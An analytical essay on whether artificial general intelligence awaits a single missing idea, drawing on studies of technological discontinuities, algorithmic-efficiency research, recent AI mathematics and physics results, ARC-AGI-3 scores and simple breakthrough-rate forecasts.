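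In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson proposes testing whether AI is an exception by measuring how unevenly citations are spread among recent machine learning papers. Larger advances usually attract more citations, though citations also partly reflect fashion. This unevenness is remarkably similar from one field to another, so Hanson would have reason to change his mind if a few machine learning papers took a far larger share than leading papers do elsewhere. A single famous paper could not settle the matter, since every field has a few.

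Paul Christiano objects that small ideas rarely have large effects without much further work. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to build a bomb. Deutsch could accept this, because he says only that one idea stands between us and "the breakthrough". But that breakthrough might still need ten years of engineering to become an AGI.

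The best reply to Minsky and Hanson is that a machine can learn its many methods. The code that defines a small language model is short, but after training the network can translate, do arithmetic and write poems, and it probably uses different internal methods for each. Minsky could therefore be right that a mind uses many methods but wrong about how many ideas it takes to build one. Entering knowledge by hand has worked less well. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, accumulated millions of hand-entered common-sense statements without coming close to general intelligence. Still, a language model gets its variety from text that people wrote, so its short code does not describe everything that went into it. Minsky himself accepted that a small structural change can vastly increase what a machine can do, and gave Turing's universal machine as an example.

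### How often progress jumps

If single ideas often had huge effects at once, the history of technology should be full of jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) looked for them in 38 trends, including building height and the speed of transatlantic travel. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine raises it to 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

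Ten events passed both tests:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic superconductor known as YBCO

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a new idea with an enormous effect. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Grace also links a jump in superconductors to a major change in basic science, and a jump in bridges to a new theory of bridge design.

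Most of the other jumps had little to do with a new principle. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping, and then all the earlier improvements counted at once. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a ship that size was a good idea. It ran at a loss for years. Grace leaves open whether insights cause more jumps than steady development does.

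Important ideas also often fail to produce a jump. Penicillin caused no jump in progress at reducing American deaths from syphilis, partly because an effective treatment already existed. AI Impacts found no clear jump in the number of books after the printing press, although the time in which book production doubled fell from 104 years to 43. It also found no jump of even ten years' progress in computer chess, or in image recognition when AlexNet, the network that started the present boom in deep learning, won a competition in 2012. AI Impacts uses this record against the argument that AGI may depend on one simple algorithm, because people have invented many simple things but large jumps have remained rare.

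Estimates of how common large jumps are depend on how the sample was chosen. About 32 per cent of the trends the researchers studied contained at least one large, robust jump, but they had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies, of which 12 seemed to have had a big jump. It assumes that about a third of those 12 would pass the stricter test for a large, robust jump, which would leave 8 per cent of the sample.

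The criterion is also much harder to meet in a fast-moving field. One well-known estimate is that the efficiency of training language models doubles every eight months. At that rate, a ten-year jump would require training to become about 33,000 times as efficient, and an idea that made it 1,000 times as efficient overnight would count as a jump of less than seven years. The survey is therefore good evidence that sudden departures from a trend are uncommon, but weaker evidence that single ideas in AI have small effects.

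### What made language models more efficient

That estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of models. The paper credits the transformer with a sevenfold gain, about 20 per cent of the total over nine years. The percentage is on a logarithmic scale because efficiency gains multiply. In a later version of the estimate, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold and the transformer's part was 60-fold, about 40 per cent. If these figures are right, most of the improvement came from other innovations.

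Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find those innovations by experiment. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing power each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM, the recurrent network that was the usual choice before the transformer. The figure would have been 21.7 if every gain had combined perfectly, so the gains overlap and cannot be divided neatly among ideas.

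The team then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. In the curves they used to describe the results, the avoidable part of a network's error is proportional to *C*^(−0.093) for the transformer and *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where *C* is the computing power used in training. To match a transformer trained with *C*, an LSTM therefore needs computing power proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computing power multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

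The team extended these curves to about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023, though the largest models used more.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
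| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second change corrected a mistaken rule that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020. Under that rule, a developer with 100 times as much computing power would make the model about 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of text should each grow about tenfold. The correction can be stated in one sentence, but discovering it took many expensive training runs, and the mistake did little harm until models became very large.

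So two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and it depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, whereas leading models have hundreds of billions or more. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the curves fixed to the small-scale measurements. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho finds the argument about scale persuasive but doubts that the curves can safely be extended across five orders of magnitude.

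The result also shows how one idea can look like a steady stream of ideas. If developers invented nothing after the transformer and simply trained larger ones every year, their methods would seem to improve each year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not relative to an earlier transformer. Some of the smooth progress that seems to support Hanson may therefore be the growing effect of a single change.

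Even the transformer fails the strict test for a key idea. The fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers approach the same lowest possible error, so an LSTM with enough computing power could match any transformer. But a developer who needed hundreds of times as much computing power would usually have had to give up, so whether an idea is indispensable can depend on the budget.

Since the transformer, many smaller improvements seem to have mattered more than any single idea. Byrnes estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that changes to the core learning method, such as better network components, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He checks this against Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of cheaper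 hardware (6-fold), better learning methods (5-fold), software better suited to the hardware (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). No single factor dominates this breakdown, though it is a guess.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models on different combinations of public training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved mostly through the kind of work Hanson has in mind, such as collecting more pages, extracting the text properly and filtering out the bad parts. But Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest single change, the introduction of the transformer. They also warn that careful filtering may help small models more than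 large ones, and that many improvements in method were valuable because they made very large training runs possible.

These studies disagree less than they seem to. From 2012 to 2023, one change probably produced most of the gain from better methods, at least in large models. After 2019, the gain seems to come from many small improvements, especially in data. Gundlach and colleagues think that at about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, a tiny amount by present standards, the whole gain from better algorithms may be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware over ten years.

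The count could still change. Gundlach's team assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain and another that estimates 20-fold at large scale. Forethought also thinks that training models to reason step by step, with rewards for answers a computer can check, probably produced the largest single gain of the last few years. Nobody has measured that gain in the same way, and the method seems to work poorly in small models.

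If the missing idea also works only at large scale, larger computers could make it easier to find. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by an obvious margin, whereas in a small experiment the difference might have seemed too small to matter. Gundlach's team adds that some algorithms might even do worse than existing ones until someone runs them on a very large computer. Deutsch guesses that he could write an AGI on his own computer if he knew how, but if the idea is of this kind, he would have little chance of recognising it by trying it there.

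## Whether current AI already has the missing ability

If an idea's benefits appear only at large scale, developers could discover it unknowingly by training a large enough model. Deutsch said in 2025 that he used to think no computer could hold an open-ended conversation without being an AGI, and that ChatGPT had proved him wrong. He still did not consider ChatGPT an AGI, because he saw no sign that it could create explanations. The mathematics and physics of 2026 offer far more evidence on that point than he had then.

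### The test Deutsch accepted

On 24 September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model had solved quantum gravity, finding a theory that reconciles quantum mechanics with general relativity. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* quotes Altman as adding that the model would also have to tell the story of how it found the answer, which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on this one. Altman asked whether that would make it an AGI, and Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

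Deutsch cares as much about the story behind a solution as about the solution itself. He argues that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your*. When someone types in a problem for a model to solve, that person has already made the choice.

Passing this test would convince Deutsch, but failing it means little, since no human has solved quantum gravity either. A model's good account of how it reached its answer would not be enough by itself, because such accounts can be wrong. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how their model Claude added 36 and 59. It estimated the rough size of the sum on one path and worked out the last digit on another, but when they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. People also misreport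 how they reach answers, so a false account would not prove that a model had no ideas of its own.

Physicists might also be unable to tell whether a model had succeeded. A physicist's article in Science 2.0, *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), points out that people have already built elaborate candidate theories and no experiment picks out any of them. Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that avoids this difficulty. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 and astronomers have since confirmed many times. But far less text survives from before 1911 than present models train on, so a failure might only reflect a lack of data. The training data could also include one of Einstein's main clues, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, which he published in 1907. And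 if the experimenters asked the system for a new theory of gravity, they would have chosen the problem for it.

### What people and AI contributed in mathematics

Mathematics provides cleaner evidence, because a proof-checking program such as Lean can confirm an answer regardless of how it was found. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. OpenAI had given it the problem during a routine evaluation. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the same distance occurs more often than in the arrangement most mathematicians believed to be the best possible. In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Alberto calls this the first prominent open problem that AI solved autonomously.

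OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi reports that the company tried one model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. The model used an average of three hours' worth of computing for each solution it found. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families. If each family settled one of the problems, the success rate was about 9 per cent. People chose the problems and wrote the prompt, but the model did nearly all the mathematics.

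In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own methods in two of the solutions, a trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He said the two problems "could not be farther apart" and called the solutions "deeply creative". Deutsch could reply that the model got the trick from papers by Sauer and others. But Sauer also cites the common view that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse. If using a known trick where nobody expected it does not count as creative, much of human mathematics doesn't either.

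The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved more human guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November after working with Claude for about six weeks. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts his approach with the October release because his expertise played a major role in repeated attempts to get closer to the result. Alpöge said Claude left him behind near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a press report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Lean's developers certified the proof the day after the announcement, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

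In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found no evidence that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, which sometimes takes only a fast search. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI working alone solved some of the 32 leading problems resolved in six months, and people working with AI solved others.

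These results weaken Deutsch's argument that nobody can get new explanations from a program by setting it a testable objective. Lean can check a proof that nobody has seen before, so at least in mathematics, people can specify what would count as an answer without knowing the answer. His argument is stronger in physics, where no program can check whether an explanation of dark matter is true.

### A theory of gravity written with GPT-6 Astra

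*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) is the closest thing so far to an attempt at Altman's test. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, considers the region between two events, bounded by the light spreading out from the earlier one and the light converging on the later one. Physicists usually begin with a fixed spacetime and treat gravity as small quantum ripples in it, which leads to infinities. Chandrasekaran instead solves Einstein's constraints on the region's boundary, keeps only the quantities that can vary independently, then applies quantum rules to those.

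He obtains a finite value for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The result would be infinite if he first expanded the calculation in powers of the gravitational constant. He also recovers the known formula for black hole entropy, including a small correction that Ashoke Sen had calculated by a different method.

In his acknowledgements, Chandrasekaran credits months of back-and-forth work with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model, for "several of the calculations and proofs". The work used about 400 million tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that in an earlier project he chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged whether the answers mattered, while AI agents developed calculations, explored alternatives and checked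 arguments. If he worked the same way here, Astra did not choose the problem, so the paper would fail Altman's test even if the theory were right.

The paper probably does not solve quantum gravity. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, who works on a rival theory, wrote that it does not even come close, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. General relativity requires that the laws of physics do not depend on the choice of coordinates. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) points out that the paper makes this an axiom but does not prove that any consistent theory satisfies all its axioms. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* adds that the theory leaves out matter, relies on one step that a footnote calls heuristic, and offers nothing to measure. *Quantization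 of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (Ciambelli and Klinger, 2026), published four months earlier, takes a closely related approach.

The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, whom Rzeczpospolita also quotes, thinks the work in the paper would have taken years before AI. The paper is therefore good evidence that Astra can do a lot of skilled work in physics, but weak evidence that it can find a new explanation.

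A smaller result from early 2026 comes closer to what Deutsch means by conjecture. Andrew Strominger and three other physicists had stalled on a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro guessed an answer and that a more powerful internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists had chosen the problem, and they spent a week checking the solution by hand. Strominger said he briefly felt he was working with a creative person, but added that this was "all psychological".

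Nathaniel Craig divided the work differently in an October paper on defining the Standard Model (the theory of the known particles) on a grid of points. In a statement quoted in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he says that he proposed the strategy and revised it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts, and that Astra then led the proof. Nobody would call a human colleague uncreative for making either model's contribution, but in both cases people had decided what was worth explaining.

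### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing whether an AI can work out for itself what to do. It is a set of simple turn-based games from ARC Prize, an organisation that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but all the leading models scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

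In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model. Under the setup ARC Prize uses for all models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. Under a setup adapted to OpenAI's systems, it also kept an internal record of its earlier reasoning, and software condensed the record when it grew long.

| Reasoning effort | Shared setup | OpenAI setup |
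|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal under the shared setup but hardly at all under the other. Astra was probably spending much of its extra effort repeating reasoning it had already done. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. It scored 7.8 per cent when the software discarded its reasoning after each move and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

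A score of 62.7 per cent does not mean that Astra failed more than a third of the games. Under the rule that ARC Prize published in March, the score for a completed level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finished every level but needed 26 per cent more actions than that player would score about 63 per cent.

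The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates how much the setup (the "harness") contributed. In March, researchers had tried a setup written by hand for one of the games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The OpenAI setup worked across the games because it improved the model's memory without giving it instructions on how to play. In July's dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, Chollet had accepted such general settings as fair, provided every customer could use them.

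But this memory lasts only while the model is playing. Astra's weights stay the same, so finishing a game does not make it a better player. The gap between the scores shows how much a model gains from remembering its own reasoning for an hour, but not whether it could learn over a year. ARC Prize also warns that near-perfect scores on closed games do not prove AGI, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Astra worked out goals that the games' designers had set, but it did not have to decide which game was worth playing.

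### Whether scaling is enough

When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, according to Latent Space. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it arrived years earlier. In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he argues that a model must learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word of any text, and that once it can use language, people can ask it to do an unlimited range of things. To him, the first large language models were general but not very good, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. On this view, nothing essential has been missing for years, and developers have only had to make a general system better.

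His definition is weaker than the usual one, which requires a machine to do the full range of human cognitive work. A system may accept any request and still fail at many of them. But the case for scaling does not depend on his definition. A few years ago, language models could not reliably multiply large numbers, and their successors now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If the approach had been missing a key idea, one might have expected progress to stop well short of this.

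But not all of that progress came from scaling. Latent Space calls Astra "lightly looped", which normally means that a network sends its intermediate results through some of its layers more than once. Developers have also trained models to reason by rewarding answers that a computer can check. And better memory raised Astra's highest ARC score by 37 points without a larger model. Supporters of scaling can answer that these are ordinary engineering improvements and that none is among the best ideas ever. That is a reasonable answer to Deutsch, though it concedes that larger models alone did not produce the progress.

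Joscha Bach, who also spoke to Musser, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much more from far less data. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. This gap suggests that people learn in some way that current models don't, although a child also learns by seeing and touching, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped.

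Current models are also uneven. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi finds that the November version of Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. If proving theorems and understanding requests came from one general ability, it would be strange for a model to be so much better at proving theorems. The gap would be less strange if training had rewarded answers that are easy to check.

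### Asking questions and understanding answers

Many critics now say that AI can answer questions but cannot pose them. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes a colleague who denied that AI was creative because it had never come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. He adds that mathematicians take years to recognise a question as great, and AI has been able to do independent mathematical research for less than a year, so no machine could have met the colleague's standard yet, however creative it was.

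The charge is only partly true of Deutsch. He dropped open-ended conversation as a criterion after a machine had met it, but his demand that an AGI choose its own problems predates the recent proofs. In 2012 he wrote that an AGI might decide in the middle of a chess game to play for something other than a win.

Researchers could test this ability without waiting for a question to become famous. They could let AI agents choose what to work on, mix their questions with some from human mathematicians, and ask experts which they would want to pursue. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* suggests why AI might do badly. Mathematicians form new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and over the years they develop a taste for which are promising. A model that keeps nothing from its last thousand attempts has less opportunity to develop that taste, unless developers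 train a later model on records of those attempts.

Terence Tao drew a related distinction in a July lecture between solving open problems and building theory. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, discusses the lecture in *Two critical updates re*. He saw no evidence at the time that Astra could build theory, and he suspected that OpenAI's main advance was finding out which problems a certain kind of search could solve. The October results cover a wider range of mathematics than he had seen when he wrote, but people still wrote the list of problems.

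The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians should be able to understand and share a proof, so that they can see why a theorem is true without trusting anybody. The Riemann proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, and Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered the mathematics around it. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, said that the AI proofs she has examined bury the ideas, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026).

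This is a good objection to the way companies publish proofs, but it does not show that the proofs contain no ideas. VentureBeat reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators soon rewrote the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of its original length, and that readable accounts were beginning to appear. Some AI results are also easier to understand than others. Geordie Williamson, a mathematician in Sydney, compares two that Alpöge obtained with AI. The first, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, showed mathematicians that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way, and they quickly understood it. The second, a month later, was a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of plus and minus ones with a special pattern, but it gave no clue to how anyone could have thought of it.

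If mathematical explanations count, AI has at least sometimes produced what Deutsch would have to call a new explanation. No result so far meets the other half of Altman's test, which requires the machine to find its own problem and explain why it matters.

### Continual learning

If something is still missing, the most widely discussed candidate is continual learning. Richard Sutton, who helped create reinforcement learning (training by reward), has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to work on it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation of it, so what an agent learns in training will be only roughly right, and it must keep correcting itself for as long as it acts. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. His criticism is awkward for people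 who believe in scaling, because his essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a favourite of theirs.

One obstacle is that networks gradually lose the ability to learn. In 2023, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell two categories of image apart, then another two, and so on. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. Ordinary training, called backpropagation, starts with random connections and adjusts them after each error. The team's remedy, *continual backpropagation*, goes on supplying fresh random connections. It gives each artificial neuron a usefulness score, roughly

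average size of its output × total strength of its outgoing connections.

The program occasionally replaces the least useful neurons, except those too new to have had time to become useful. Each replacement starts with random incoming connections and with its outgoing connections set to zero, so at first it doesn't affect the rest of the network. If it helps, ordinary training strengthens its outgoing connections. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, with a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per step, the program replaces one neuron every ten steps. Networks trained this way kept learning new pairs of categories.

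The rule fits on a page, so it would easily count as one idea. But it mainly solves the problem of learning new things. It spares useful neurons from replacement, but ordinary training can still change their connections and damage old knowledge. Sutton says that such forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm. He may be right, but results from small networks that sort images are weak evidence about a model trained on much of what people have written.

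Sutton's larger plan, a design he calls OaK, also has more parts. An agent picks out interesting features of its experience, sets itself the subproblem of bringing about each one, learns how to do it, and plans using what it has learned. Such an agent comes closer than present language models do to choosing its own problems, although a reward fixed from outside still determines its ultimate goal.

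### World models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI mainly lacks a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what each action would change. He does not expect a system to get a good world model from text. He also does not want the system to predict every detail of a video, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move.

In his approach, one network turns what a camera sees now into a short list of numbers, and does the same for what it sees a moment later. Another network predicts the later list from the earlier one and the action taken. The lists can therefore omit details that nobody could predict. To plan, the system tests many sequences of actions in its model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

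The first network can easily make every prediction perfect by giving the same numbers for every image, but the model is then useless. In March 2026, Lucas Maes, LeCun and colleagues presented LeWorldModel, which prevents this with one extra rule that makes the numbers spread out in a bell curve. It has about 15 million adjustable numbers, and a single graphics processor can train it in a few hours.

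Predicting a summary instead of a picture might well count as a single key idea. But LeCun's 2022 plan for a complete system had six modules, including separate modules for memory, perception and a built-in measure of discomfort that serves as its basic motivation. A better world model would much more obviously help a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen than help anyone find a new theory.

Language models may also be acquiring world models without LeCun's method. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to keep track of the game and plan its moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated because he had long argued that AI needs symbolic models of this kind, but he added that nobody knew how robust the ability was. Unlike a kitchen, a game on a grid has exact rules that fit in a few lines.

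AI may lack continual learning and world models, but animals have both, so neither can be the idea Deutsch hoped to find in the difference between humans and apes.

### Search over programs

Chollet's candidate is closer to Deutsch's account of thinking. He wants AI to solve a new problem by searching for a short program that accounts for the examples it has seen. Each program is a guess, and the system discards it if it gets an example wrong. In a puzzle that shows a few pairs of grids, for instance, the right program might be "reflect the first grid, then fill in any enclosed squares".

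The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 50 basic operations, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, programs of ten steps. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about three years to try them all. Chollet therefore wants a neural network to suggest which operations look promising. If it narrowed the choice to three at each step, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, programs would remain. The search would then take a fraction of a second, but it would fail if the network left out the right operation even once.

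Combining search with intuition is easy to state as an idea, and programmers have used it for years in chess and Go. To become a general intelligence, such a system would also need to build a library of useful pieces from the programs it finds, so that it could solve harder problems in fewer steps, and that looks like at least one more idea. Astra's shorthand rules suggest that language models already do something similar when they reason, though ARC Prize did not show that Astra searches for its rules the way Chollet proposes.

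A search also needs a way to reject bad guesses. The examples do this in a puzzle, the results of each move do it in a game, and a proof checker does it in mathematics. A physicist who wonders why galaxies rotate as they do can reject many ideas by comparing them with observations, but first has to notice that the rotation needs explaining. Chollet's method starts once somebody has supplied the examples, and it doesn't cover how a machine would find one fact more puzzling than another.

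## Forecasts that count the missing breakthroughs

Forecasting when AI will reach the human level requires knowing both how many ideas it lacks and how often researchers find such ideas. Forecasters rarely state that rate, although a simple model shows how much the predicted date depends on it.

### From a number of ideas to a date

Suppose that important ideas arrive at random but at a steady average rate of λ a year, like clicks from a Geiger counter. In *t* years researchers then find λ*t* ideas on average, and

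chance of at least one = 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*)

chance of at least two = 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*) (1 + λ*t*).

If ideas arrive at a rate of one per decade, the expected number in three years, λ*t*, is 0.3. The chance of finding one missing idea in that time is about 26 per cent, and the chance of finding two is about 4 per cent. If the rate triples, the chances rise to about 59 and 23 per cent.

| Average rate | One idea missing | Two missing | Five missing |
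|---|---|---|---|
| One per decade | 26% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| Two per decade | 45% | 12% | 0.04% |
| Three per decade | 59% | 23% | 0.2% |
| One per year | 95% | 80% | 18% |

The table gives the chance of finding every missing idea within three years. If ideas arrive at a rate of one per decade, needing two ideas instead of one makes success seven times less likely, but at one per year it makes little difference. So two people can agree that a single idea is missing and still disagree about the date by decades, because they assume different rates.

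Deutsch's comparison of human and ape DNA can at most help in choosing which column to use. It cannot supply the rate, because the roughly six million years that the human genetic changes took to accumulate reflect the pace of natural selection in apes, not the pace of research.

Past breakthroughs in AI give a very uncertain estimate of how often they occur. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has named the transformer and AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, as examples of the kind of breakthrough he means. Two such events in the 14 years from 2012 to 2025 make one every seven years, which gives a 35 per cent chance of another within three years. Also counting AlexNet in 2012 and the training of models to reason in 2024 raises the chance to 58 per cent. Even with an agreed list, two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence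 range runs from one every 58 years to one every two years, so the chance of another within three years could be anywhere from 5 to 79 per cent.

The model also leaves out the time needed to turn the last idea into a working AGI. If that took engineers two years, researchers would have to find the idea within one year to meet a three-year deadline. At one idea per decade, the chance of that is about 10 per cent instead of 26.

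### Hassabis's count and his dates

Hassabis has estimated both the number of breakthroughs still needed and the date of AGI several times within a year. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI was five to ten years away and would probably take one or two more breakthroughs, according to RTVI's *В Google предсказали появление сверхразумного ИИ в ближайшие 10 лет*. In January he repeated both figures to Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. His standard for AGI was demanding. It would have to come up with theories like general relativity, invent new genres of art, and have the physical skill of an athlete, which the usual definition leaves out.

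By late April Hassabis expected AGI in about 2030. In *Demis Hassabis*, an interview at an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, he listed continual learning, long-term reasoning, greater consistency and some aspects of memory as unsolved. He still thought that at most one or two big ideas were missing, but now put the odds that any were missing at about 50-50. In May he told an audience at Stanford that AGI would come in 2030, plus or minus a year, according to McDowell (2026). Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that in October he expected it within two to three years.

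In a steady-rate model, waiting does not bring a discovery any closer. If one idea is missing and ideas arrive on average once a decade, the average wait is ten years, and it is still ten years if nobody has found the idea a year later. The model therefore cannot explain by itself why Hassabis's estimated wait fell from between five and ten years to two or three within ten months. Somebody must have found an idea, or he must have come to believe that fewer were missing or that researchers were finding them faster.

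His count changed between January and April, and by more than it seems. If ideas arrive at a rate of one per decade, and either one or two are missing with equal probability, the chance of having everything within three years is about 15 per cent. Adding an even chance that nothing is missing raises that to about 57 per cent. Allowing for the possibility that no new idea is needed therefore changes the forecast far more than deciding between one and two.

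Hassabis explained that doubt with the game of Go. AlphaGo found a brilliant new move, but he wants a system that could invent Go itself from a short description, such as a game that takes five minutes to learn and several lifetimes to master. He thinks current systems cannot do this and that something is probably still missing. But he also said that a sufficiently creative person might get such a result from the systems available then, in which case the problem would be how people use them.

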